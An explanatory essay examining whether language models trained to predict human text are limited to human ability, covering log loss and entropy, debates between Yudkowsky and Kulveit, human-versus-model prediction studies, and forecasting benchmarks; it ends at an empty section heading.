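# What a system trained to predict human text would have to be able to do

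## The claim and the kind of system it concerns

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers begin by training them on a single task, which is to predict what comes next in a stretch of text that people have written. Many newcomers naturally conclude that such a system only learns to copy people, and so has a human ceiling, meaning that it cannot exceed the ability of the people who wrote the text.

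People who hold the claim disagree about where the limit is. Some expect a model to perform near the level of the average writer, since most of the text it learns from is average. Others put the limit at the level of the smartest people in the training text, a view that *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, describes and rejects. Silver and Sutton (2025) give an expert version of the claim in *The Era of Experience*. They grant that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but they think that imitation by itself "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields. They argue that developers are using up the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that no existing text contains new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside what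 people now understand.

Only the second reason concerns a ceiling (the first is about supply). But a theorem's absence from the training text does not settle whether a system that learned from that text could derive it, since every theorem was also absent from the books its discoverer had read.

The ceiling is easily confused with a related claim about where facts come from. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) points out that developers can generate endless examples of a task format, such as summaries, but cannot make up the facts that go into the summaries, which have to keep coming from people. She contrasts this with games, where a program gets its information by playing. She may well be right, but that would not settle whether the ceiling exists, since a historian who depends entirely on archives can understand a war better than anyone who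 fought in it.

### Five abilities that good prediction would need

The contrary argument starts from the training task. Some of what people write would be very hard to predict, even for the people who wrote it, so a system that predicted all of it well would need abilities that people lack. One proponent listed five of them in an online discussion in April 2023:

- Much text reports events, such as the result of a match, the movement of a share price or the outcome of a scientific study. To predict those passages well, a system would have to forecast the events.
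- Some computations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. A computer multiplies two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering the primes from their product can be out of reach. If a writer starts from the primes and prints the product first, the predictor has to go the hard way.
- People labour over some texts for months. A model that produced the same text a hundred times faster would have an advantage over them even if it wrote nothing they could not.
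- The available text covers more subjects than any one person has mastered, and a model that had absorbed it might make good decisions that nobody with a narrower education could make.
- Models extrapolate to some degree beyond their examples. With a suitable prompt, one might produce the text that a slightly smarter person than its writers would have written.

These abilities would not all exceed the same limit. A very fast and widely read model could outdo any single person yet write only sentences that some specialist could have written. That would be weak evidence against the claim made by Silver and Sutton, who have new theorems in mind. A model would challenge their claim more seriously if it forecast events better than the best forecasters, inverted a computation that nobody can invert, or reasoned better than the most able writer in its training text.

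The proponent attached two qualifications to the list. The first is that no system can predict human text perfectly. If a diary reports the toss of a fair coin, no amount of intelligence can determine the result from the words before it. The perfect predictor is therefore a limiting case, useful for working out which abilities the task calls for. The second qualification is that a real, imperfect predictor may have weaker versions of many of these abilities. A model can improve its predictions a great deal by learning grammar, common facts and the conventions of newspapers before learning anything about factoring numbers becomes worthwhile. The five abilities are not guaranteed to improve in step with overall accuracy, and some may not appear.

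### How a text predictor works

A text predictor is a system that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, while tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German word *Trägheit* (inertia), which is split into three tokens.

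The same book shows a model predicting the next word after "So long and thanks for". To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses a vocabulary of only four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens, and it may use tens or hundreds of thousands of words of preceding text.

Training turns such probabilities into a score. The training program takes a passage that somebody wrote, shows the model the beginning and looks up the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty for that token is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability:

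loss = −log₂ *p*

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a token that the model gave a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for one given 1/8, and 10 bits for one given 1/1024. The loss is zero if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and infinite if it gave that token a probability of 0. In the textbook's example, the loss is about 1.2 bits if the next word is "all" and about 3.6 bits if it is "that".

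The program then supplies the true token, whatever the model predicted, and scores the model's prediction of the next one. After averaging the loss over a batch of tokens, it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made this average a little smaller. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

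Using the logarithm means that the losses on successive tokens add up to the loss on the whole text. If a model gives 1/2 to one token and 1/8 to the next, it gives the pair a probability of 1/16, and the loss on the pair is 1 + 3 = 4 bits, which is minus the logarithm of 1/16. A model that lowers its average log loss is thus raising the probability it gives to the text as a whole. Log loss also penalises overconfidence. In the diary with the coin tosses, a model that gives heads and tails 1/2 each has a loss of 1 bit per toss. A model that always gives heads 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits when heads comes up but 3.3 bits when tails does, for an average of about 1.7.

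For the human ceiling, the most important fact about this formula is that its only input is the probability of the token that came next. It leaves out how able the writer was and why the token was hard to predict. Jurafsky and Martin give several sentences with the last word missing, including "The square root of 4 is" and one that asks for the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Arithmetic helps with the first and literary history with the second, but the penalty for a miss has the same form in both, as it would if the missing word were the winner of next year's election.

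To generate text, a program samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to the model's probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, the program draws "all", and on the next step "the" has a probability of 0.77. Developers usually use a setting called temperature to make likely tokens somewhat more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Always choosing the most likely token produces generic, repetitive prose.

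The intuition about copying probably comes from sampling. Text sampled from an accurate predictor resembles the text it trained on, errors included. If the predictor is given half a page by a bad speller, it gives high probability to further misspellings. But to do that it has to detect that the writer spells badly, and the same model will spell correctly when it continues an encyclopaedia article. The quality of a sample depends on the text that came before it, so an ordinary sample is weak evidence about the most the model can do.

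### Ideal predictors, base models and products

People arguing about the ceiling tend to shift between quite different kinds of system. One kind is the ideal predictor, which has unlimited computation and always gives the best probabilities that the preceding text supports. Nobody can build it, but people reason about it to find out what the prediction task requires.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It has a fixed number of parameters, was trained on a finite amount of text, and does a limited amount of computation for each token. Its training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. If the model correctly "forecasts" an event from before that date, it may only be reproducing information from its training text.

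The products people use in 2026 are further removed from text prediction alone. Their developers give a base model several kinds of additional training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions, each with a suitable response. In preference training, people mark the better of two responses, and the developers train the model to favour responses like the one chosen. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. A product may also include a web search tool, which lets the model read about events after its knowledge cutoff.

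A product's abilities are not automatically evidence of what it learned from prediction. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards right answers, whether or not any person would have written them. If a 2026 product proves a new theorem, Silver and Sutton can accept the proof and keep their position, because they doubt imitation in isolation and want systems to learn from experience as well. The proponent of the five abilities made the same distinction in 2023, noting that reinforcement learning could in principle take a model beyond what prediction alone gives it.

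People who reject the ceiling sometimes cite the wrong kind of evidence. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an answer drafted in early 2025, cites AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from a large stock of human games and went on to beat the best human players. AlphaGo shows that a system can start from human examples and surpass humans. But it also improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward, and it searched through possible continuations during play, so we can't infer much from its success about how far the human games alone would have taken it.

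A more everyday example has the same problem. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes asking an old Llama model how many faces each half of a cube has after a cut. Llama answered three, while a modern model works out the right answer (six, if the cut is parallel to a face). That is real progress, but modern models differ from old ones in size, training text and later training, and the example doesn't show which of those differences caused the improvement.

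Failures are also hard to interpret. A model may decline a request because of later training or the developer's standing instructions. Jurafsky and Martin report that Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4 included a line against providing information that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that declines to discuss nerve agents may still have learned a good deal of chemistry. To find out what a model has learned from prediction alone, researchers need to test base models or compare a base model with its further-trained version. Even a base model's failure would not show that an ideal predictor must fail, because the base model may have been too small.

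### Objective, learning and display

Three questions apply to each of the five abilities, and their answers can differ: whether the training objective rewards the ability, whether a real model learns it, and whether the model shows it when asked.

Whether the objective rewards an ability depends on the text and the formula, so one can often find out without running anything. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of a model that has to predict the planetary positions the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded in his journal in the late 1500s. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion, but a model that had worked them out would predict his entries better, so training would reinforce whatever in the model helped it do that.

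Whether a real model learns the ability is an empirical question, because training may settle on a simpler method that predicts nearly as well. According to the same answer, nothing in principle prevents a model from surpassing the people it learned from, but current models look "not quite there yet". A note mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A later note adds that AI systems have since begun to do novel mathematical work, but this evidence does not show how much of that ability comes from prediction and how much from later training.

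We also cannot infer what a model does internally from the simplicity of its training objective. Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced brains that can do arithmetic without thinking about either. His best evidence is a study by researchers at Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model tracks its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares that position with other quantities by rotating the curve. Nobody designed this method. Training produced it because line breaks are tokens, and predicting them badly increases the loss. Humans can count characters too, so the finding does not directly show whether such a model could exceed human ability. It is, however, evidence against the view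 that the model merely looks up which token most often follows the last one.

The abilities a model shows depend on its prompt. Nearly all conversations sampled from a base model without a prompt will sound like ordinary people, because ordinary people wrote most of the training text. If the prompt opens with two mathematicians working on a problem, the same model will produce something quite different. A poor answer may therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to draw it out. A good answer is better evidence of what the model can do, provided that the answer was not already in the training text.

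## Why the prediction objective does not stop at the writers' ability

Part of a text predictor's average log loss comes from real unpredictability in the text, which no predictor can remove, and the rest comes from errors in the predictor's probabilities. For a good deal of text, a model as able as the writers would still make such errors, so the training objective does not imply a ceiling at human ability.

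### Entropy and excess loss

Take a single point in a text. Let *q*(*x*) be the true probability that token *x* comes next, given everything before it, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability the model assigns to *x*. Token *x* turns up with probability *q*(*x*) and costs −log₂ *p*(*x*) when it does, so the expected loss, summed over the whole vocabulary, is

expected loss = −Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

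Since log₂ *p*(*x*) equals log₂ *q*(*x*) minus log₂ [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)], this sum splits in two:

expected loss = −Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ *q*(*x*) + Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]

The sum on the left is the entropy, which does not contain *p*, so changing the model does not affect it. The sum on the right is the excess loss, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly and positive otherwise. It cannot be negative because the natural logarithm of a number *t* is never more than *t* − 1. Setting *t* = *p*/*q*, multiplying by *q* and summing shows that Σ *q* ln(*p*/*q*) is at most 1 − 1 = 0, since each set of probabilities adds up to 1. Turning the fraction over reverses the sign, so the excess loss is at least 0.

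Suppose that the next word in a weather diary is "rain" with probability 0.9 and "sun" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. A predictor that gives each word 1/2 pays 1 bit whichever comes up, so its excess loss is 0.531 bits. Other predictors do better or worse:

| Probability given to "rain" | Expected loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
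| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.522 | 0.469 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.469 | 0.208 |

A model could get from the top row to the third by counting earlier entries or by learning some meteorology, and either would lower its loss by 0.531 bits. That reduction doesn't depend on the diarist's skill as a forecaster, so training rewards any ability that lowers the excess loss, including abilities the writer of the text never had.

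The "true probability" of a continuation is the probability that an ideal predictor with unlimited computation would give it based on the preceding text. If that text determines what comes next, the entropy at that point is zero, even if no living person could work out the answer. The prime factors of a large printed number are an extreme case. Text that looks random to every human reader may therefore leave a predictor with a lot of excess loss that a more able one could avoid.

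The reward for removing the excess loss can still be very small. If tokens like the one in the diary make up a millionth of the training text, a model that eliminates their excess loss lowers its average loss by about half a millionth of a bit. We can use the decomposition to work out which way training pushes, but not whether the push is strong enough to produce the ability.

### Predicting a text and writing one

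Predicting a particular text can be harder than writing it, because the writer often has information that the reader has not yet reached. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing up their cases. A note might describe a patient's symptoms and then give the diagnosis. If the doctor waited for a biopsy before writing the note, she only has to copy down the result. A predictor that has read as far as the symptoms must put a probability on every disease that could have caused them. To do that as well as possible, it would have to be better at diagnosis than the doctor was before the biopsy came back.

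The writer also has more freedom than the predictor. Someone writing a plausible case note can choose any disease that fits the symptoms, while the predictor is scored on the one the doctor recorded. The same holds for a joke, a proof or a line of verse, where there may be hundreds of acceptable continuations.

However, some of this difficulty doesn't support the argument. If a novelist makes up a four-digit number for a character's hotel safe, and any number would have done, a predictor has to spread its probability over 10,000 possibilities, and its loss is about 13.3 bits. Predicting the number is much harder than making it up, but the loss is all entropy, so training cannot reduce it. The argument against the ceiling rests on cases like the diagnosis, where the symptoms carry information that a better diagnostician could use.

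### What the text records

Diseases are part of the world, and a doctor's note records one whether or not the doctor understands it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short essay from October 2022, bases its argument on this. "GPT-N" stands for a future version of OpenAI's GPT, trained only to predict text. The essay rejects one argument that human ability limits such a model. According to that argument, the model doesn't need to know the genome of the next pandemic virus to predict the text, because nobody knows that genome and so it isn't in the text.

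In reply, the essay argues that the process that produced the text includes everything the writers were in contact with. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Suppose the training text includes many games that Stockfish played against itself. A person may have typed them in, but that person's skill at chess doesn't affect the moves. To predict the moves as well as possible, the model would have to play at Stockfish's level.

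In a made-up example with 30 legal moves, a predictor that knows only the rules might give each move a probability of 1/30, for a loss of 4.9 bits. A strong human player might narrow the choice to three moves that seem equally good, for a loss of 1.6 bits. A predictor that could calculate as deeply as the engine might give the actual move a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. The loss keeps falling after the predictor surpasses the best human players, and the formula doesn't treat their level differently from any other.

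The essay gives two meanings for the claim that a model has "learned chess". The first is that the model's parameters might contain something that works as a chess engine. The second is that one could build a short, fast chess program that gets its moves from the model. The program would give the model the opening of a supposed game between two Stockfish engines, play the move the model predicts, add the opponent's reply and repeat. The second meaning can be tested without looking inside the model. It also explains why the heading on the game matters, since the same model should predict beginners' moves if the heading listed two beginners as the players.

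The essay does not claim that a real model would learn to play this well, and the model's architecture might not allow it. One reader objected that models trained on good collections of chess moves did not reach human strength unless their developers added something else, such as search or reinforcement learning. That is a reasonable doubt about particular systems, but it does not affect the essay's main point that one cannot infer a limit on a model's chess from the fact that people typed the text.

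The ceiling fails even if it is set by the most able process recorded in the text, human or mechanical, instead of the most able writer. Chess games between engines are consistent with this weaker ceiling, since Stockfish is itself a strong player, but the doctor's note is not. The disease that produced the biopsy result has no skill at diagnosis, yet predicting the result requires that skill. The same is true of astronomical observations, like those in Tycho Brahe's journal, and of experimental results.

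### Yudkowsky's argument and Kulveit's objection

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) combines these points in a more ambitious argument. He asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the Internet, and whether this task would demand no more than human intelligence, or no more than that of the smartest person who wrote any of the text. He answers that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of whatever generated the text. He borrows the idea from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

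Yudkowsky contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of system in which one network produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and a second network is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network can succeed by producing any face that looks real, whereas a language model has to put probability on the text that actually came next. Yudkowsky concludes that the language model's task is much harder.

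He also argues that a good predictor need not be much like the thing it predicts. A person who can predict how flint will split does not, for the most part, behave like flint. Similarly, an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes on stage need not be prone to those mistakes herself.

He says that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was still less intelligent than a human in many ways, but he calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that its training task is "harder than being an actual human". He thinks it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking the way people do, since their task is both different from being a human and harder.

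Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected to these last steps in a comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that predicting text does not cap a model at human intelligence. But he thought it made no sense to compare the task with "being a human", since a human is a system that performs tasks rather than a task itself.

Kulveit argued that the supposed difference in difficulty disappears if we describe humans by the task their brains perform. Part of that task is predicting sensory input, and doing this perfectly would also require understanding nearly everything. He mentions a friend who worked on the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson. To follow those data, the friend's brain needed a model of what comes out of an enormous number of particle collisions after a complicated arrangement of detectors and computers has processed them. *Next-Token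 Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar parallel from predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain uses a model of the world to predict its next sensory input, then adjusts its connections in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. The essay calls this a close but inexact analogue of training on text.

If brains and language models both face tasks of unlimited difficulty, that difficulty can't explain how able either of them is. Kulveit gives the example of offering someone a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. The task is very hard and the reward is large, but the offer doesn't make anyone smarter. Some people are also motivated to try to predict lottery numbers, and we learn very little about their minds from the fact that the task is impossible.

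Kulveit thinks that what a system learns depends on its limits. A brain and a language model each have a finite amount of computation for reducing prediction error, and they will use it where each unit reduces the error most. A bounded predictor that meets a list of invented words would probably use little of its computation to reconstruct the mind that invented them. Kulveit also thinks that because a model's limits differ from a brain's, the model might predict people in a very inhuman way, or it might arrive at the same methods that people use.

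Yudkowsky replied that Kulveit had read him too broadly. He had meant that being an actual human is not enough to do the language model's task, and he meant this as a reply to the common argument for a human ceiling. He agreed that it would be false to claim that predicting text is harder than every task one could say a brain is working on. Kulveit agreed that the argument for a human ceiling is wrong, but he still held that some of Yudkowsky's steps did not support the conclusion.

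Yudkowsky and Kulveit agree that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. One later reviewer suggested reading Yudkowsky's essay as a claim about slope. On this reading, some of the small changes that would reduce the loss of a model with roughly human abilities lead to abilities greater than human ones. Kulveit's objection does not contradict that claim, and the decomposition into entropy and excess loss supports it.

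The objection is considerably stronger against Yudkowsky's last step. We can infer very little about how a real model thinks from the fact that human ability is not enough for perfect prediction, because real models predict imperfectly. Another reviewer complained that the title makes a claim about what GPTs *are*, while the essay defends only a claim about what they are trained to do. I think that complaint is fair, and it matters here because the human ceiling also concerns what real models can do.

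A different critic accepted that a perfect predictor would be extraordinarily capable but considered this irrelevant, because nobody had shown that existing architectures, at a realistic size and with a realistic amount of text, could come close to that performance. The critic put the burden of proof on Yudkowsky. A defender answered that the essay was rebutting people who claimed to know that models could not surpass humans, and that the rebuttal requires only that surpassing them be possible. Both can be right. Arguments from the objective remove one reason to believe that human ability is a ceiling, but measurements are needed to show how capable actual models are.

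### People and models at the same task

The most direct measurement is to have people do the model's task. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did this in 1951 to estimate the entropy of printed English. In one version, a reader guessed a passage one character at a time, and Shannon supplied the right character after each miss. The reader got 89 of 129 characters right on the first try. In another version, the reader kept guessing until the right character came up, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. From these counts, he calculated an entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for readers who had seen the preceding 100 or so letters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.75 bits.

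A language model's loss also puts a limit on the entropy. Because excess loss is never negative, the entropy of a body of text cannot be higher than the average loss of any predictor on it. Such results often come as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to 3 bits, the loss of a predictor that is choosing blindly among eight equally likely tokens. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured three openly available models on passages from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, using passages kept out of training:

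| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Approximate loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 125 million | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 17.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | 12.5 | 3.6 |

The entropy of these passages is thus at most about 3.6 bits per token, though the margins of error are wide. The entropy is the same for all three models, so the gap of roughly 1.2 bits between the smallest and the largest is excess loss in the smallest. We can't compare these figures directly with Shannon's, because a token usually contains several letters and the texts are different.

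For some years people believed that humans predicted text better than language models did. Shlegeris and colleagues trace one widely cited comparison, which gave humans a perplexity of about 12 and OpenAI's GPT-3 one of 20.5, to a 2020 presentation. The human figure came from an earlier experiment in which people rated how human various sentences looked but didn't predict any text. The experimenters fitted a curve relating those ratings to the perplexity of some small, weak language models, then extended it far beyond the data to the point where human text would lie. The two perplexities also came from different collections of text.

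Shlegeris and colleagues built a game in which players saw a random stretch of web text, guessed the most likely next token, saw the right one, and went on to the next. Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses. Some were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory, and the others were members of a Facebook group. On average they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M did better than every player.

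Accuracy at the first guess is not what training rewards, however, since a model has to assign a probability to every token. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a text, so the researchers needed an indirect method for their second experiment. Suppose a player would give the true token *y* a probability *h*(*y*). The player's probabilities over the whole vocabulary add up to 1, and dividing them all by *h*(*y*) gives

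1 / *h*(*y*) = Σ *h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)

We can recover *h*(*y*), the probability a person gives the true token, by asking only how likely other tokens seem compared with it. The researchers used GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to pick plausible alternatives, and weighted the answers to correct for this selection. Each player saw a passage and two tokens, one of them real, and chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the real one. Fifty-four people took part, and the analysis used 1,640 comparisons. The estimated human perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small.

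This second result is less reliable than the first. It covers only 120 points in the text, assumes that all the players would have given the same probabilities, and penalises people who are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. But the method tends to make the humans look better than they are, because it underestimates the loss of any predictor that differs from GPT-2 small, by up to about half a bit in the researchers' tests.

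One objection is that the people were unpractised, while the models had trained on the task with enormous amounts of text. The players also had to read a screen, make a conscious guess and enter it in an unfamiliar program, and tokens are odd units for a person to guess. One critic argued that we can learn very little from the game about how well the brain predicts language during normal reading, and that people learn a language from far less text than a model needs.

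The game only partly answers this. Seven players each made more than 500 guesses over roughly five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably, so part of the models' lead may come from how text is split into tokens or from rare names, which this filter often removes. The researchers thought some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best players would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

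Measuring reading times avoids the problem, because readers need neither practice nor conscious guesses. People read a predictable word faster than an unpredictable one, so the time they spend on each word is indirect evidence of how strongly they expected it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews this research. In earlier studies, models that predicted text more accurately also matched human reading times more closely. From about 2022, the match got worse as models became still more accurate, because they assigned high probabilities to words that slowed human readers down.

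Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. A typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" is likely to predict "Tupelo", which many people would not. One analysis found that models predicted proper names of this kind much better than readers did, and that the gap was larger for more powerful models. Models trained on less text match human reading times better, as we'd expect if the extra knowledge is responsible.

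Models also keep a nearly perfect record of what came earlier in the same text. When a passage repeats, a model may give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them less accurately and don't read them as quickly as they would if they remembered every word. Misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat" (where "man" is the verb) cause people severe difficulty, but their words are only mildly surprising given a model's predictions. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model may be able to keep track of several possible sentence structures at once. They describe some of the evidence as preliminary and correlational, and reading time is only a rough guide to what a reader expected.

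These comparisons give good evidence that language models became better than ordinary readers at predicting text several years ago. The models' advantage seems to come largely from knowing more facts and remembering more words. Silver and Sutton could accept both points, since recalling a fact such as Elvis's birthplace takes no scientific insight. The comparisons also tested models against individual readers, who were seldom specialists in the subject of the text. Kulveit remarked that humanity as a whole would probably beat GPT-4 if each person studied one other person's writing in depth and predicted only that.

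Better prediction doesn't necessarily bring better writing. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 even though GPT-2 was better at guessing tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues' explanation is that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to allow for all of them, including details that don't affect coherence. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* set out a related argument by Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models. Each token a model generates may take it slightly further from the human text it trained on, so its errors can accumulate. In the commenter's example, ChatGPT writes a chess commentary that reports the capture of a queen still on the board, then continues as though the capture had happened. Others replied that people also make and correct such slips, and that a model might learn to do the same. A low log loss doesn't show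 whether a model has learned this, because during training it always receives the true preceding tokens and never has to recover from its own mistakes.

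## Forecasting events that text reports

Some tokens in a news report depend on what happened in the world. A story about a football match might describe the teams' recent form and injuries before naming the winner. A model that has read only as far as the injuries can predict the winner's name well only by forecasting the match. The same is true of outcomes in stories about company earnings and court cases, and of results in a scientific paper that describes its methods first.

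### What a better forecast saves

Suppose that a newspaper describes every game before it reaches a sentence beginning "The home side", and that the next word is always "won" or "lost". If home teams win 60% of games, a model that knows only this base rate gives "won" a probability of 0.6 every time. Its average loss per result is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits

Another model uses the opening paragraphs to sort the games into two groups of equal size. The home team has an 80% chance of winning in one group and a 40% chance in the other, so the overall rate is still 60%.

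| Games | Loss using the base rate (bits) | Loss after sorting (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Home team has an 80% chance | 0.854 | 0.722 |
| Home team has a 40% chance | 1.088 | 0.971 |
| All games | 0.971 | 0.846 |

Sorting the games saves about 0.125 bits per result. A model that judged football better could sort them more finely and save more, even if it already predicted results better than the newspaper's pundits. But the saving is tiny. If a report has 600 tokens and the model loses 3 bits on each, the total loss is 1,800 bits, and sorting the games reduces it by less than 0.01%.

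A model can often predict a reported result without forecasting it. Newspapers usually put the result in the headline, and scientific papers state their findings in the abstract, so the model can rely on earlier text when the result comes up again. The result may also appear elsewhere in the training text, which the training program normally shuffles rather than presenting in date order. A model may therefore learn a league's final table before it reads a preview from the first week of that season. If it has memorised the result, its loss on the token that gives the result is already close to zero, so skill at forecasting would not help.

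This applies most to elections, cup finals and other events that thousands of documents mention. A model with limited parameters cannot memorise every minor-league game or every small company's accounts, so it predicts those better by making a sensible estimate. Training therefore gives some reward for forecasting, but mostly on obscure events and in small increments.

### Surprise after the cutoff

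Events from after a model's knowledge cutoff make a fairer test because the model cannot have memorised them, and a model trained only on old text lets researchers run such a test over many decades. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They measured talkie's log loss, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. (A byte holds one letter or space of ordinary English.)

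The loss rises after the cutoff, most noticeably for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. We would expect this pattern if the model could anticipate the near future somewhat better than the distant future. However, some later text got past the team's filter, so the model can give details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would make the 1930s and 1940s look more predictable than they were.

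The measurement also depends on how hard the wording is to predict. A description of a moon landing contains names and terms that hardly anyone used in 1930, and these add to the model's loss whether or not it could have foreseen a moon landing. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" for other tests, with the same architecture but trained on web text. Its losses on the same descriptions would help show how much of the rise comes from the wording. The team calls the measurement an early attempt and hopes to find out how forecasting improves with model size and weakens with distance in time.

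Daily Oracle, a benchmark by Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), scores models on whether their answers are correct rather than on surprise. *Are LLMs Prescient?* describes a program that turns each day's news into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Over about four years of news, the models' average accuracy fell by 21.5% on the true-or-false questions and by 11.3% on the multiple-choice ones. Giving the models news articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Some of the decline must come from models no longer being able to recall the answer, and some probably comes from reasoning about a world that has changed since training. A test that used only old events would not reveal either effect.

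### Predicting the results of studies

Scientific papers offer a more precise version of the test, because they describe the experiment before the outcome. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) used this structure in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Their benchmark, BrainBench, pairs the abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with an altered copy that reports a different finding. For example, the copy might say that activity in a brain region fell when it actually rose. Neuroscientists read both versions and chose the one they thought was real. For a language model, the version with the lower log loss counted as its choice.

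The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average and the human experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The method uses the models' ordinary token probabilities, so it tests pure text prediction about as directly as any study has. Versions of the models further trained for chat did worse than the base models, so we can't attribute the result to that training.

But choosing between two finished results is easier than proposing one. Scientists also write their abstracts after seeing the data, so the opening sentences may lean towards the finding. The models were much less accurate when given only the sentences that differed, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but we can't tell from this whether they relied on the scientific content or on wording that hinted at the result. In a later study, Luo and colleagues trained a small model of 124 million parameters mostly on neuroscience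 papers, and it matched the experts. That makes it less likely that the task requires deep reasoning. Thorough knowledge of which results tend to follow which methods may be enough.

For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond in each condition. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was no lower for studies that were unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, which is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't recalling the results. However, GPT-4 had further training after it learned to predict text, and a model of human text ought to have an advantage in predicting how people answer surveys.

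Experiments on AI systems seem to be harder to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. Standard models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several thousand earlier pairs and connected it to a program that looks up papers. This version was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Fine-tuning on a few thousand pairs could hardly have taught the model the whole field, but it may have taught the model to use what it had already learned. If so, the standard models had learned more from predicting text than their scores suggest.

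### The tournaments of 2026

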